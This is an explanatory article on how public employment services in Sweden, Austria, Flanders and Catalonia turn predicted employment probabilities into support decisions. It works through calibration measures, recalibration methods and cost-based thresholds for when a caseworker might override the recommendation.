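# Calibration of predicted employment probabilities and when a caseworker should override the algorithm

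## How employment services turn a predicted chance of work into a decision

In statistical profiling, a public employment service uses a model to predict how likely each registered jobseeker is to find work, or to stay unemployed, within a set period. The service then uses the prediction to decide who gets help. The practice dates back to the United States in the 1990s, and Rambjer (2025) reports in *Prediction versus Discretion* that roughly a third of OECD countries now have it. The main reason is that coaching, training courses and language classes are expensive, and many jobseekers would find work without them. An agency that could identify those people in the first week could spend its budget on the others. Governments also hope for consistency, since two caseworkers may judge the same person differently.

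The steps are similar across countries. A jobseeker registers and provides information such as age, schooling and past jobs, and the agency adds data from its own records. From these inputs the model computes a score, usually a number between 0 and 1, for a precisely defined outcome, such as full-time work within six months. The agency uses one or more thresholds, set in advance, to sort jobseekers by score into categories, each with a recommendation about support. A caseworker then talks to the jobseeker and makes the decision. A decision that differs from the recommendation is an override.

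An employment probability of 0.40 is a prediction that about 40 in 100 people with that score will find work in the period, and calibration measures whether they do. The agency separately chooses the threshold that determines who should get a training course.

### One jobseeker in Sweden, 2022

Suppose a 41-year-old woman loses her job in Sweden and registers online with the Public Employment Service on March 10, 2022. Rambjer reconstructed the rules that would apply to her from staff interviews, internal documents and the agency's data. The form asks for her age, gender, country of birth, education and any disability, then for the occupation she wants, her experience in it and the hours she is looking for. The agency's database adds the days she has spent on its register and the programmes she has been through in the past ten years. Her postcode adds local unemployment, median income, the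 share of residents with secondary education, the mix of households and the share of non-European citizens. The model uses 26 inputs in all. The developers could use only data from a single database, so the model relies heavily on the postcode and distinguishes poorly between neighbours.

The model is a neural network, which passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and can pick up combinations that nobody specified in advance. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of how the Swedish agency explains its decisions, reports that the network was trained on 1.1 million snapshots of past jobseekers from a ten-year period and estimates the chances of 14 future employment statuses. The score is the sum of two of these estimates, which Rambjer identifies as the chances of full-time and part-time work within six months.

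Rambjer warns against reading this sum as a probability. Adding the probabilities of full-time and part-time work gives the probability of either one only if nobody can be counted under both. Otherwise, the sum is too high by the probability of being counted under both. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* treats the sum as an estimated chance of finding a job, which is valid if the 14 statuses are mutually exclusive. The training data was also incomplete. When the agency checked case files by hand, 20–25% contained notes of a job or full-time studies missing from the registers used to train the model.

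Suppose the woman's score is 0.31. In March 2022, the threshold for anyone unemployed for up to 250 days was 0.2, so her category would be Independent Search, and she would look for work largely on her own with the agency's digital tools. If her score were below 0.2, the recommendation would be Intensive Support, which means labour market training, education, language courses or a referral to a local office for a closer assessment.

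Within two weeks she has a remote meeting with a caseworker, whom the booking system picks more or less at random. The caseworker sees the recommendation, Independent Search, but not her score of 0.31, and would see the same recommendation for a score of 0.95. The caseworker can correct wrong or outdated inputs and run the model again. Among people the agency had already profiled at registration, the first profiling by a caseworker changed the recommendation 5% of the time. The jobseeker also answers eleven standard questions, including ones about her Swedish, her health and how many jobs she plans to apply for this month. The caseworker is then supposed to weigh both her chance of finding work without help and how much a programme would improve it.

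The caseworker makes the final decision, but in 2022 this discretion was restricted for the agency's middle category, Job Search Assistance, in which private companies provide coaching, CV writing, interview practice and job referrals. A caseworker needed a committee's approval to place someone there against the recommendation. The agency strongly advised against taking someone out of the category, and caseworkers who did so had to record a reason.

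The caseworker follows the recommendation, and the woman searches for work on her own. The agency reviews such cases every six months, so her next meeting is on September 22, day 196 of her unemployment. Suppose the model gives her 0.31 again. On September 8, however, the agency changed its thresholds. The 0.2 threshold now applies only up to day 180, after which the required score rises with the length of the spell. If the required score is, say, 0.35 by day 196, her 0.31 is too low and the recommendation becomes Job Search Assistance. If her review had taken place on September 7, day 181, the same score would have left her in Independent Search.

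Most recommendations were for Independent Search. Among unemployment spells that began in 2022, Rambjer counts 34,674 such recommendations between September 8 and the end of the year, compared with 4,953 for Job Search Assistance and 1,511 for Intensive Support. The sample excludes people under 25 and some people with a history of long-term unemployment, so the true share recommended for support was probably higher.

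Job Search Assistance, publicly called Prepare and Match, is for jobseekers with scores in the middle of the scale. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* lists the three possible outcomes: too near to the job market, suitable, and too far away. A lower score can therefore change the kind of help recommended, not just the amount. If the woman's score had dropped from 0.31 to 0.15 by September, her recommendation would have changed from Prepare and Match to Intensive Support.

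The labels are also easy to misread. Under the thresholds of December 2020, a person who had been unemployed for two weeks and had an estimated 40% chance of finding work counted as "too near", although they were more likely to spend six months without a job. The agency set the thresholds partly to hit enrolment targets that depended on its budget, adjusted them from time to time, and did not mention them in its decision letters.

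### What changed in April 2023

The agency replaced the model in April 2023 because it performed poorly. By the agency's figures, the old version classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification, and the new one classifies 74.9% correctly. This kind of accuracy measures only how often predictions fall on the correct side of a cutoff, not whether 31 in 100 people with a predicted probability of 0.31 find work.

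The new model is trained on data from everyone on the register, not only new arrivals, and includes the length of the current spell as an explicit input. Previously, the moving thresholds mainly accounted for spell length. Caseworkers can now override in any direction without asking a committee. They also see a ranked list of the factors that mattered most for the prediction. Rambjer dates this list to the 2023 version, but *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, which draws on correspondence with the agency from 2021 to 2023, describes a list of ten factors without tying it to the update, so some caseworkers may have had one earlier. Rambjer still described the 2023 version as current in October 2025, so it is probably still running at the end of 2026.

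### Austria: two predictions and a favoured middle

Austria's Public Employment Service, the AMS, designed a system that makes two predictions for each jobseeker. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, an analysis of the system's technical and policy documents, describes a short-term model for the chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and a long-term model for the chance of at least 180 days within two years. Jobseekers above 66% on the short-term model went into group A (high prospects), those below 25% on the long-term model went into group C (low prospects), and everyone else went into group B.

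The method was logistic regression, which is much easier to follow than a neural network. Each characteristic of a jobseeker (an age bracket, a health impairment, a type of work history) has a coefficient. The model adds up the coefficients that apply to get a total z, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The developers published an illustrative model that subtracted 0.14 from z for women, which set off a public row. The deduction is small, but it can change which group someone near a threshold is placed in. If it applied in the short-term model, which has a threshold of 66%, a man with a predicted chance of 0.67 would be in group A, while a woman with otherwise identical inputs would get 0.64 and be in group B, where she would receive more support. Near the 25% threshold of the long-term model, a similar deduction could move a woman down into group C.

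Sweden accounted for the length of unemployment by moving the thresholds. Austria instead built separate models for twelve points in a spell of unemployment and for four populations: people with a complete employment record, people with a fragmented one, people with a "migration background" and young adults. It modelled two outcomes for each combination, which made 96 models.

The AMS gave two accounts of how it chose the 66% and 25% thresholds. According to the developers' first paper, the thresholds maximise the sum of sensitivity (the share of people who found work whom the model had correctly identified) and specificity (the share of people who did not find work whom the model had correctly identified). The AMS later told Austria's equal treatment ombud that it had set them so that errors would tend to fall in group B, where a misclassified person would not lose support. These aims differ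 and may produce different thresholds.

Group B was the safest group to be in because most of the support was meant for it. The AMS reasoned that people in group A would find work anyway, and that expensive programmes did little for those in group C. It is less clear how much support group C would have lost. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* reports that the group would have received less support and moved to an outside institution for supervision. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, which draws on later court documents, reports that it would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures and lost only expensive specialised training. These accounts can both be true, since a few costly courses may account for a large part of the budget.

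Austrian advisers had more information than Swedish caseworkers did in 2022. They interviewed the jobseeker before finalizing the assessment, received a computer-generated explanation of the classification, and could ask a designated colleague in their regional office to check whether it was plausible. PPC Land reports that the software could not overwrite a value an adviser had corrected.

The system is not in use. Austria's data protection authority stopped it in August 2020, a few months before the planned nationwide launch. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that a court annulled that decision in September 2025, but that the AMS had long since deleted the data and its head, Johannes Kopf, ruled out reviving the system. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) mentions the tool's "continued use", which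 seems to be a mistake.

### Flanders: a model in daily use

The Flemish employment service, VDAB, still runs its model every day. According to VDAB's *Werkzoekendenbericht augustus 2026* (2026), the model estimates each jobseeker's chance of working at least 28 days within six months, counting temporary agency jobs, part-time jobs and on-the-job training contracts. This threshold is much easier to meet than Austria's 90 days of unsubsidised work, so a predicted probability of 0.50 describes quite different prospects in Flanders and Austria.

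VDAB sorts jobseekers by their "distance to the labour market", which VIONA, a Flemish labour market research programme, defines as the estimated chance of finding work within six months. A chance above 50% counts as a short distance, 35 to 50% as a medium one and anything below 35% as a long one. At the end of August 2026, the three groups held 17%, 26% and 58% of the 219,218 registered jobseekers without work. VDAB also uses its counsellors' assessments to assign people to groups, and it puts people who are partway through a training course in the medium group and people with certain health or welfare problems in the long one.

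Support in Flanders may also depend little on the predicted probability. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, found that the algorithm assigned only a small fraction of the jobseekers they studied to counselling. Others chose counselling themselves or were selected by counsellors. VDAB (2026) tells its partner organisations that a counsellor judges whether intensive guidance is the most suitable step. From 2027 VDAB will offer basic and specialised support, and the choice between them will depend on how far a person's circumstances make it hard for them to work.

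### Scales that run the other way

Many profiling models predict unemployment instead of work, so a high score means poor prospects, the opposite of what it means in the Swedish and Flemish models. According to Black, Smith and colleagues, the American system of 1993 predicted either how long a claimant would be unemployed or the probability that the claimant would use up all of their benefits. It forced claimants with high predictions into employment and training services early on. Denmark has used a simple decision tree that gives any jobseeker who is not confident of finding a job an 83% risk of future unemployment, whatever the other inputs.

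Subtracting a predicted risk of unemployment from 1 gives the chance of finding work only if the two outcomes are exact opposites over the same period. A 30% risk of having no work at all in the next six months means a 70% chance of finding some in that time. But a 30% risk of long-term unemployment, which usually means more than twelve months, does not determine the chance of finding work in the first six.

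### A simplified case

Suppose an agency uses one model to predict each jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months, and gives support only to people below 0.45. (This threshold is made up, though it would fall within the Flemish middle band.) The agency would refuse support to a jobseeker with a predicted probability of 0.47 and to one with 0.85.

If the scores are accurate, 53 in 100 people like the first jobseeker will find no work in six months, compared with 15 in 100 people like the second. If the caseworker sees only the category, as in Sweden in 2022, the two cases look the same on screen. With slightly more money, the agency might have set the threshold at 0.48, which would have given the first jobseeker support. The second would have got support only if the threshold had been above 0.85.

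## What calibration means and how it is measured

The forecasts for the two refused jobseekers, at 0.47 and 0.85, are only right if the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for every score s that it gives, a share s of the people with that score find work within the stated period. With Y = 1 for someone who finds work and Y = 0 for someone who does not, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s

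Calibration describes groups, so one person with a score of 0.47 who is still unemployed after six months does not show whether the model is well calibrated. If only 30 of 100 people with that score had found work by then, the agency would have reason to worry.

### Calibration, discrimination and accuracy

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person who found work has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

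A model can be calibrated without distinguishing at all between jobseekers who will find work and those who won't. Suppose 40% of an agency's jobseekers find work within six months, and a model gives every one of them a score of 0.40. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the people with that score do find work. But it is useless for choosing who should get a training course, because if the agency offered one to everyone scoring below 0.45, every jobseeker would get one.

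A model can also rank jobseekers well but be poorly calibrated. If every score from a calibrated model with a good ranking is halved, the ranking stays the same, and so does the AUC. But the jobseeker at 0.85 now has 0.425 and the one at 0.47 has 0.235, so both fall below the threshold of 0.45. The agency would refuse support only to people whose original score was at least 0.90.

Accuracy is the share of people the model puts on the right side of the threshold. Suppose a calibrated model gives 0.47 to 100 people and 0.85 to another 100. The agency refuses support to all 200, and counts a refusal as correct if the person finds work. Since the model is calibrated, 47 + 85 = 132 of them will find work, so accuracy is 66%. If the model had given them 0.70 and 0.99 instead, it would have badly overstated everyone's chances, but the agency's decisions and accuracy would have been the same.

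### Measuring calibration

Take 400 invented jobseekers, each with one of four scores. Six months later the agency counts how many found work.

| Score | Jobseekers | Expected to find work | Found work | Observed share | Observed share minus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100 | 15 | 24 | 0.24 | +0.09 |
| 0.35 | 100 | 35 | 44 | 0.44 | +0.09 |
| 0.47 | 100 | 47 | 42 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 85 | 72 | 0.72 | −0.13 |
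| All | 400 | 182 | 182 | 0.455 | 0 |

The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), which divides the number of people who found work by the number the model predicted would. Here it is 182/182, or exactly 1, which is the ideal value, but only because the model's underestimates for people with low scores cancelled out its overestimates for people with high scores.

A calibration curve plots the observed share against the score to show where the errors are. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. The curve for this table starts above the diagonal, at 0.24 for a score of 0.15, and ends below it, at 0.72 for a score of 0.85. The scores are too extreme, which is a common fault in models that fit their training data too closely.

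The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. The analyst sorts people into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the observed share in each bin, drops the minus signs and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of people. With one bin per score, the ECE is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.05 + 0.13)/4 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. With two bins, one for scores below 0.5 and one for the rest, it drops to 6.5 points because errors in opposite directions share a bin and partly cancel. With a single bin, the errors cancel completely and the ECE is zero.

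Small samples have the opposite effect. Even if a score of 0.47 were exactly right, the observed share would typically differ from it by about 13 points among 10 people, 4 points among 100 and 0.4 points among 10,000, purely by chance. The 5-point gap at 0.47 in the table may therefore be chance, but the 13-point gap at 0.85 almost certainly is not. Splitting a small sample into many bins will make a well-calibrated model look bad, and two ECEs are comparable only if the analysts used similar bins and samples.

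The integrated calibration index (ICI) replaces bins with a smooth curve fitted to the outcomes, and averages the curve's distance from the diagonal over everyone in the sample. A curve passing exactly through the four points in the table would give 0.09 again. The result still depends somewhat on how the analyst smooths the curve. The ICI also averages over the whole scale, so a model with a small ICI can be poorly calibrated around 0.45 if few people have scores there. An agency with a threshold of 0.45 most needs accurate scores in that range.

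The Brier score comes from weather forecasting and covers calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between score and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

For the 400 jobseekers it is 0.2274, and lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.0089 − 0.0295 + 0.2480

Reliability is the average squared gap between the score and the observed share, so it is zero for a calibrated model. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's observed share and the overall share of 0.455, and it is large if the model separates people well. Uncertainty depends only on how common the outcome is, and here it is 0.455 × 0.545, or 0.2480. If a model gave everyone a score of 0.455, its reliability and resolution would both be zero, and its Brier score would be 0.2480.

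Most of the Brier score therefore depends on the share of jobseekers who find work rather than on the model. If only 10% found work, a model that gave everyone 0.10 would have a Brier score of 0.09, far better than 0.2274, even though it didn't distinguish between jobseekers at all. This makes it risky to compare Brier scores between countries or years.

### Recalibration

An agency can often repair bad calibration without building a new model, by converting each score into a better one. A common method is logistic recalibration, which fits two numbers, an intercept a and a slope b:

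ln(s′ / (1 − s′)) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s))

Here s is the old score and s′ is the new one. With an intercept of a = 0 and a slope of b = 1, the scores don't change. A negative intercept lowers every score, and a slope below 1 moves extreme scores toward 0.5. For the 400 jobseekers, the best fit is an intercept of −0.08 and a slope of 0.58, which changes the four scores to 0.25, 0.39, 0.46 and 0.72.

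Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions. It requires only that a higher old score never leads to a lower new one, and within that limit it follows the observed shares as closely as possible. In the table, people with a score of 0.47 found work slightly less often than people with a score of 0.35. The method merges the two groups and gives both their combined rate, so the new scores are 0.24, 0.43, 0.43 and 0.72.

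Both methods lower the first jobseeker's probability from 0.85 to 0.72, so that person still gets no support. The jobseeker at 0.47 gets a place on the course under isotonic regression, which lowers the probability to 0.43, but not under logistic recalibration, which lowers it to 0.46. The data are not enough to decide between these two estimates, because the 0.43 comes from 200 people and has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

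Neither method improves the model's ranking of people, so neither can fix poor discrimination. Both require the original scores and later outcomes of people who were not in the training data. A few hundred people may be enough to correct the intercept, but isotonic regression can fit noise, so it is safer with thousands. The data should also be recent, but an agency must wait six months to learn who found work within six months, and a year to learn who became long-term unemployed.

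### Catalonia: good ranking, bad probabilities

Few calibration results for jobseeker profiling have been published. Junquera and Kern (2025) believe their paper, *From rules to forests*, is the first in the field to measure calibration across the whole range of scores. They used records from the Catalan employment service, which sorts jobseekers with a set of rules. One rule adds up points for things like work experience, skills and the unemployment rate in the person's occupation to give an employability score from 0 to 139. Officials chose the points by judgement, without fitting them to data.

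Junquera and Kern built four statistical models as alternatives to the rules: a logistic regression, a penalised version that shrinks the coefficients, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a gradient boosting model (which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors so far). All four predict long-term unemployment, meaning a spell of at least 365 days, so a high score means poor prospects. They trained the models on 80% of the spells that began between 2017 and 2020, used the other 20% to set thresholds, and tested the models on spells that began in 2022.

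To compare the models with the rules, Junquera and Kern also used a restricted test set of 11,082 spells from 2022 that the service had already scored. They left out people who took part in a support programme, since support could have changed the outcome, and people who spoke neither Catalan nor Spanish, whom the service refers elsewhere.

| Method | AUC, all 2022 spells | O:E | ICI (points) | AUC, restricted set | O:E | ICI (points) |
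|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in use | – | – | – | 0.593 | 0.609 | 22.3 |
| Logistic regression | 0.742 | 0.497 | 17.0 | 0.646 | 0.937 | 12.3 |
| Penalised regression | 0.745 | 0.503 | 16.6 | 0.648 | 0.943 | 11.8 |
| Random forest | 0.758 | 0.531 | 14.7 | 0.735 | 0.908 | 3.7 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.763 | 0.603 | 11.0 | 0.696 | 1.015 | 6.7 |

On the full set, every model ranked people fairly well but overpredicted long-term unemployment by a wide margin. The logistic regression predicted twice as many long spells as occurred. The four models had similar AUCs, but the average error of the gradient boosting model was 6 points smaller than that of the logistic regression. Earlier studies concluded that flexible machine learning adds little to ordinary regression in this field. Junquera and Kern argue that this is true only of discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks people.

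All four models were better calibrated on the restricted set. The logistic regression's O:E of 0.937 was close to 1 because its overpredictions and underpredictions largely cancelled out, but its average error was still 12.3 points. The random forest did best, with an average error of 3.7 points, compared with 22.3 for the rules.

That comparison is a little unfair to the rules because nobody designed the 139-point scale as a probability, although Junquera and Kern argue that it is an intended proxy for one. Recalibration could turn the points into much better probabilities without changing the rules. The difference in AUC, 0.735 against 0.593, is the stronger argument for replacing the rules, because recalibration would not close it.

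### How a falling base rate ruins calibration

The base rate is the share of all spells that end in the predicted outcome. In the Catalan data, 32.8% of spells that began in 2020 became long-term, compared with 23.1% in 2021 and 16.6% in 2022. A model's predictions continue to reflect the base rate in its training data after the labour market has changed.

Suppose a model trained only on 2020 spells gives someone a 0.50 risk of long-term unemployment, and by 2022 the odds of long-term unemployment (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) have fallen by the same factor for everyone. The overall odds fell from 0.328/0.672 = 0.488 to 0.166/0.834 = 0.199, a factor of 0.41. This person's odds therefore fell from 1 to 0.41, which is a risk of 0.29. The ranking is unchanged, so the error does not show up in the AUC. Changing the model's intercept would correct every score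 at once.

The actual training data covered four years, with an overall rate of 25.3%. If the models had predicted that average for everyone in 2022, the O:E ratio would have been 16.6/25.3, or 0.66. The four models' ratios were worse, at 0.50 to 0.60, which means their average predicted risk in 2022 was between 28% and 33%. The fall in the base rate therefore explains much of the error but not all of it.

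The rest probably comes from the jobseekers' records. The models relied heavily on past unemployment, including the number of earlier spells and the time since the last one, and more people may have had recent spells on file after the pandemic. The share of spells above the risk threshold is consistent with this explanation. Junquera and Kern used data from 2017 to 2020 to set a threshold that picked out the riskiest tenth of spells. Their results imply that the logistic regression put about 21% of 2022 spells above it, so an agency that had budgeted for 10% would have had about twice as many people to pay for.

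The 2020 rate may also be too high. Junquera and Kern drew their samples from people registered as unemployed in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2022, so every 2020 spell belongs to someone sampled for another year. A person whose 2020 spell was still running in 2022 could enter through the 2022 sample, while someone who had found a lasting job by then could not. Long spells from 2020 would therefore be overrepresented in the training data.

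A falling base rate also changes how to interpret the good results on the restricted set. The published accuracy, precision and sensitivity figures imply that about 36% of those spells became long-term, more than twice the rate in the full test set. The service does not score every spell, and people who find work quickly may leave before it scores them. The random forest predicted about 39% for this group, which was nearly right on average. But it had greatly overestimated long-term unemployment among 2022 jobseekers in general, so its 3.7-point result is weak evidence that it would be well calibrated in another year or group.

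Regular recalibration would help, but it would have come too late here. In January 2022, the latest full year with complete outcomes was 2020, the worst year in the data. An agency that recalibrated its model on spells from 2020 would probably have raised everyone's predicted risk just as the true risk was falling.

### What a score is calibrated to

A model learns to predict the outcomes in the agency's records, which don't always match what happened. For example, the register used for the first Swedish model was missing good outcomes that were noted in 20–25% of the case files the agency checked.

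Suppose a model gives 100 people a score of 0.40, and the register shows that 40 of them found work, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. If another 20 have a job that appears only as a note in their file, the true share is 60%, and the model understates the group's chances by 20 points. A test against the same register would not reveal this error. The real error could be smaller, since some of the notes were about studies and the agency may not have checked a representative sample of files. It could also vary between groups, if some jobseekers are less likely to report a new job.

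Better outcome data exists. IFAU's *Krom* (2021), an evaluation of the Swedish pilot by the government's labour market research institute, suggests using monthly income data from the tax authority. Rambjer used payroll tax data and counted people as employed full-time if they earned at least about 17,800 kronor a month. The Swedish score uses a broader definition that includes part-time work, so a model calibrated to one outcome would be miscalibrated for the other.

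Calibration depends on which people are scored as well as on which outcome is predicted. The first Swedish model was trained on newly registered jobseekers, but the agency also used it on people who had been registered for years. According to IFAU, the chance of finding work falls from about 40% at registration to about 10% after two years. A score of 0.40 could therefore be right for a new arrival and four times the actual probability for someone with similar inputs two years later. The agency compensated by moving the thresholds, which can correct the recommendation but leaves the score wrong. *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson, 2024) compares such a score to an estimate of dementia risk that ignores the patient's age.

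A model that is well calibrated in tests can still fail if it receives bad inputs. From the pilot's launch on March 30, 2020 until August 20, the Swedish tool read the wrong country of birth and disability status for some jobseekers, for example treating some immigrants as born in Sweden. IFAU reports that the people sent to the programme by mistake were mainly too far from the job market for it.

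A model can also be calibrated on average but wrong for particular groups. Arbetsförmedlingen, the Swedish agency, compared participants whom the tool had placed at the same level of its matching service, so their chances were supposedly similar. Participants did worse if they were older, had a disability, had not finished upper secondary school or had been unemployed for longer. These differences remained after adjusting for other background factors. This is not a clean test of calibration, because a level covers a range of scores and all the participants had received support, but it is a good reason to test calibration separately for each group.

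### Is the Swedish score a probability?

The Swedish score adds two predicted probabilities, which is valid only if no one can have both outcomes. IFAU and *Too Far Away from the Job Market* treat the sum as the probability of finding work, but Rambjer does not.

Rambjer and IFAU describe the model differently. Rambjer writes that it learned from yes-or-no data on several events, which could overlap. IFAU describes 14 numbered classes and says that the agency adds the predictions for class 0 (a permanent job within 180 days) and class 3 (a fixed-term or part-time job within 180 days). Numbered classes suggest that the model assigns each person to exactly one class. The score's range, which Rambjer reports as 0 to 1, also fits this reading, because the sum of two separate predictions could exceed 1 unless the agency capped it.

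So the sum is probably a valid estimate of the probability of finding work, though none of these descriptions proves that the classes are exclusive. Caseworkers can read the score as a probability if it matches the share of people with that score who find work, and only then, regardless of how the agency computed it.

### Why 68% accuracy does not settle it

The agency's evidence for the first Swedish model is its accuracy of 68%, compared with 57% by chance. According to Berman and colleagues, the agency counted a recommendation to search independently as correct if the person had a job after six months, and a recommendation of any kind of support as correct if the person did not. Once the score has determined the recommendation, its size does not affect the accuracy figure.

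The figure also depends on where the agency set its thresholds. Berman and colleagues point out that recommending support for everyone would have been 82% accurate, because 82% of the jobseekers in the data had no job after six months. The 57% baseline is therefore generous to the tool. It is roughly the accuracy the agency would get by recommending support for about 60% of jobseekers at random, close to the share for whom the tool recommended it.

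Results for particular groups are just as hard to interpret. Accuracy was highest for people with disabilities, at 81%, but chance alone would have given 80%. For young people it was only 56%, against 44% by chance. The model improved on chance more for young people, but neither comparison measures calibration.

Researchers could test the Swedish system's calibration without access to the model if they had saved scores and later outcomes. Berman and colleagues, who knew of no published test, thought researchers would need that access. IFAU reports that the agency kept the estimated probability from every profiling in the pilot.

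## Why a score near the threshold differs from a confident one on the same side

An agency can mistakenly refuse support to someone who then finds no work, or pay for a course for someone who would have found work without it. How serious each mistake is determines where the threshold should be and how much it matters if a person ends up on the wrong side of it.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

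Let a be the cost of refusing support to someone who then stays unemployed, and b the cost of supporting someone who would have found work anyway. For a jobseeker with an employment probability of p, refusing costs a × (1 − p) on average and supporting costs b × p. Supporting is cheaper when

p < t, where t = a / (a + b)

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) traces this rule to a 1975 paper on when a patient's risk is high enough to justify treatment. The rule assumes that p is calibrated. The threshold depends only on the ratio of a to b, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

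Suppose a course costs 55 units of money. It brings benefits worth 100 on average to someone who would otherwise stay unemployed, and nothing to someone who would have found work anyway. Giving the course to someone who would have found work wastes 55, so b = 55. Refusing it to someone who stays unemployed loses the 100 but saves the 55, so a = 45. The threshold is 45/100, or 0.45.

The value of *a* is easy to get wrong. An agency that forgot the 55 it saves by refusing would set *a* at 100, get a threshold of 100/155 = 0.65, and lose money on everyone it supported between 0.45 and 0.65. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found a similar mistake in the costs published with a well-known German loan dataset. Those costs included a charge for turning away a good customer but none for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

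The gap between the two expected costs is (a + b) × |p − t|. With these numbers, each percentage point of distance from the threshold widens the gap by one unit.

| Employment probability | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of supporting | Cheaper choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 36.00 | 11.00 | Support | 25 |
| 0.44 | 25.20 | 24.20 | Support | 1 |
| 0.47 | 23.85 | 25.85 | Refuse | 2 |
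| 0.50 | 22.50 | 27.50 | Refuse | 5 |
| 0.85 | 6.75 | 46.75 | Refuse | 40 |

Refusal is right for both jobseekers in the running example, but it is better by only 2 units for the one who scored 0.47, compared with 40 units for the one who scored 0.85.

Most refusals at 0.47 will look like mistakes afterwards, because 53 of every 100 people with that probability will find no work. Refusing all 100 will cost 53 × 45 = 2,385 units. Supporting them all would cost slightly more, 47 × 55 = 2,585, because the agency would pay for courses for 47 people who would have found work anyway. As Elkan points out, it can be right to act as if the less likely outcome were true. For example, a bank may block a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

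### Doubt about the outcome and doubt about the category

A caseworker may be unsure whether a jobseeker will find work, and this doubt is greatest at a predicted probability of 0.5, wherever the threshold is. The caseworker may also be unsure whether the jobseeker is in the right category. That doubt is greatest at the threshold, where both choices are equally good on average and a tiny change in the probability reverses the recommendation.

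A threshold of 0.45 is so close to 0.50 that doubt about whether someone will find work is easy to confuse with doubt about which recommendation they should get. Sweden's threshold of 0.2 makes the difference clearer. If the Swedish scores are calibrated, someone at 0.50 is as likely as not to find work, but their score could be almost 30 points too high without changing the recommendation to search independently. Someone at 0.21 has a 79% chance of not finding work, which is a fairly confident prediction, but they would have been recommended Intensive Support if their score were two points lower. An uncertain outcome is therefore a poor reason to override the recommendation at 0.50, since the threshold already allows for uncertain outcomes.

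A caseworker who sees only the category "no support" knows that the score is at least 0.45, but not how far above it is. Supporting the person instead could therefore waste anything from 0 to 55 units. A modest piece of private information might justify an override at 0.47, but at 0.85 the information would have to be very strong.

Showing caseworkers the score would help, but in Sweden it would not be enough, because the threshold depends on how long the person has been unemployed. To compare jobseekers, Rambjer had to subtract from each person's score the threshold that applied to them on the day of profiling. An agency could show caseworkers that difference.

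Another option is to avoid a sharp threshold. AMS's letter to Austria's equal treatment ombud, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), describes plans for wage subsidies that would rise as a person's long-term chances fell. A small error in the probability would then change the subsidy only slightly. This works for money, but not for a place on a course, which an agency cannot divide.

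### How calibration errors move people across a fixed threshold

In the invented data on 400 jobseekers, 72% of those with a score of 0.85 found work, as did 42% of those with a score of 0.47. The 13-point error at 0.85 changes no decisions, because 0.72 is still far above the threshold. The 5-point error at 0.47 is smaller but does more harm. If 0.42 is the true probability, the agency should support all 100 people in that group, and it loses 3 units each time it refuses someone.

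The outcomes also show whether the model is worth using. A common test, which Rothblum and Yona build on, compares a model with the better of two crude policies, treating everyone and treating no one. Here, mistakes would lead to a loss of 10,010 units from supporting all 400 people and 9,810 from supporting none. Using the model's scores with the 0.45 threshold leads to a loss of 7,610, so the model reduces the loss by 2,200 units despite its poor calibration. Supporting the group at 0.47 as well would reduce it by another 300.

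The harm depends on how many people have scores near the threshold. In Flanders, the medium group, with chances of 35 to 50%, had about 57,000 people in August 2026, or about 3,800 per percentage point if they were spread evenly. If Flanders refused support above 0.45 and its model overstated everyone's chances by 5 points, about 19,000 people with scores between 0.45 and 0.50 would be wrongly refused support. The actual number could be quite different, since VDAB does not assign people to this group by score alone.

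The average loss per person would be only 2.5 units, because these people's true probabilities are between 0.40 and 0.45. If the error doubled and the density stayed the same, twice as many people would be on the wrong side and the average loss would double, so the total loss would be four times as large. Small calibration errors therefore cause the agency little total loss, even though each of the 19,000 people loses a course.

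Rothblum and Yona found that when an agency expects errors but does not know their direction, moving its threshold away from t reduces the worst possible loss only if t is close to 0 or 1. Their example is a doctor who treats patients with a risk above 0.05, which implies that the benefit of treating a sick patient is 19 times the harm of treating a healthy one. If predictions can be off by 8 points, a patient with a predicted risk of 0.04 has a true risk between 0 and 0.12. The true risk is therefore at most 5 points below the threshold but could be up to 7 points above it, so it is safer to treat. By their formula, the doctor should lower the threshold to 0.02.

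A threshold of 0.45 leaves room for error on both sides, so it should not change unless errors could exceed 45 percentage points. Sweden's threshold of 0.2 should also not change unless errors could exceed 20 points. If an agency knows that its scores are too high, it should recalibrate them.

### Calibration measures built for decisions

Before launching a rule, an agency can estimate the cost of the rule's mistakes from the scores alone. For the 400 jobseekers, the scores predict that 68 people will stay unemployed after a refusal and that 50 will get support they did not need, at a total cost of 5,810 units. The actual numbers are 86 and 68, and the cost is 7,610. The model underestimates low chances and overestimates high ones, and both errors lower the estimated cost.

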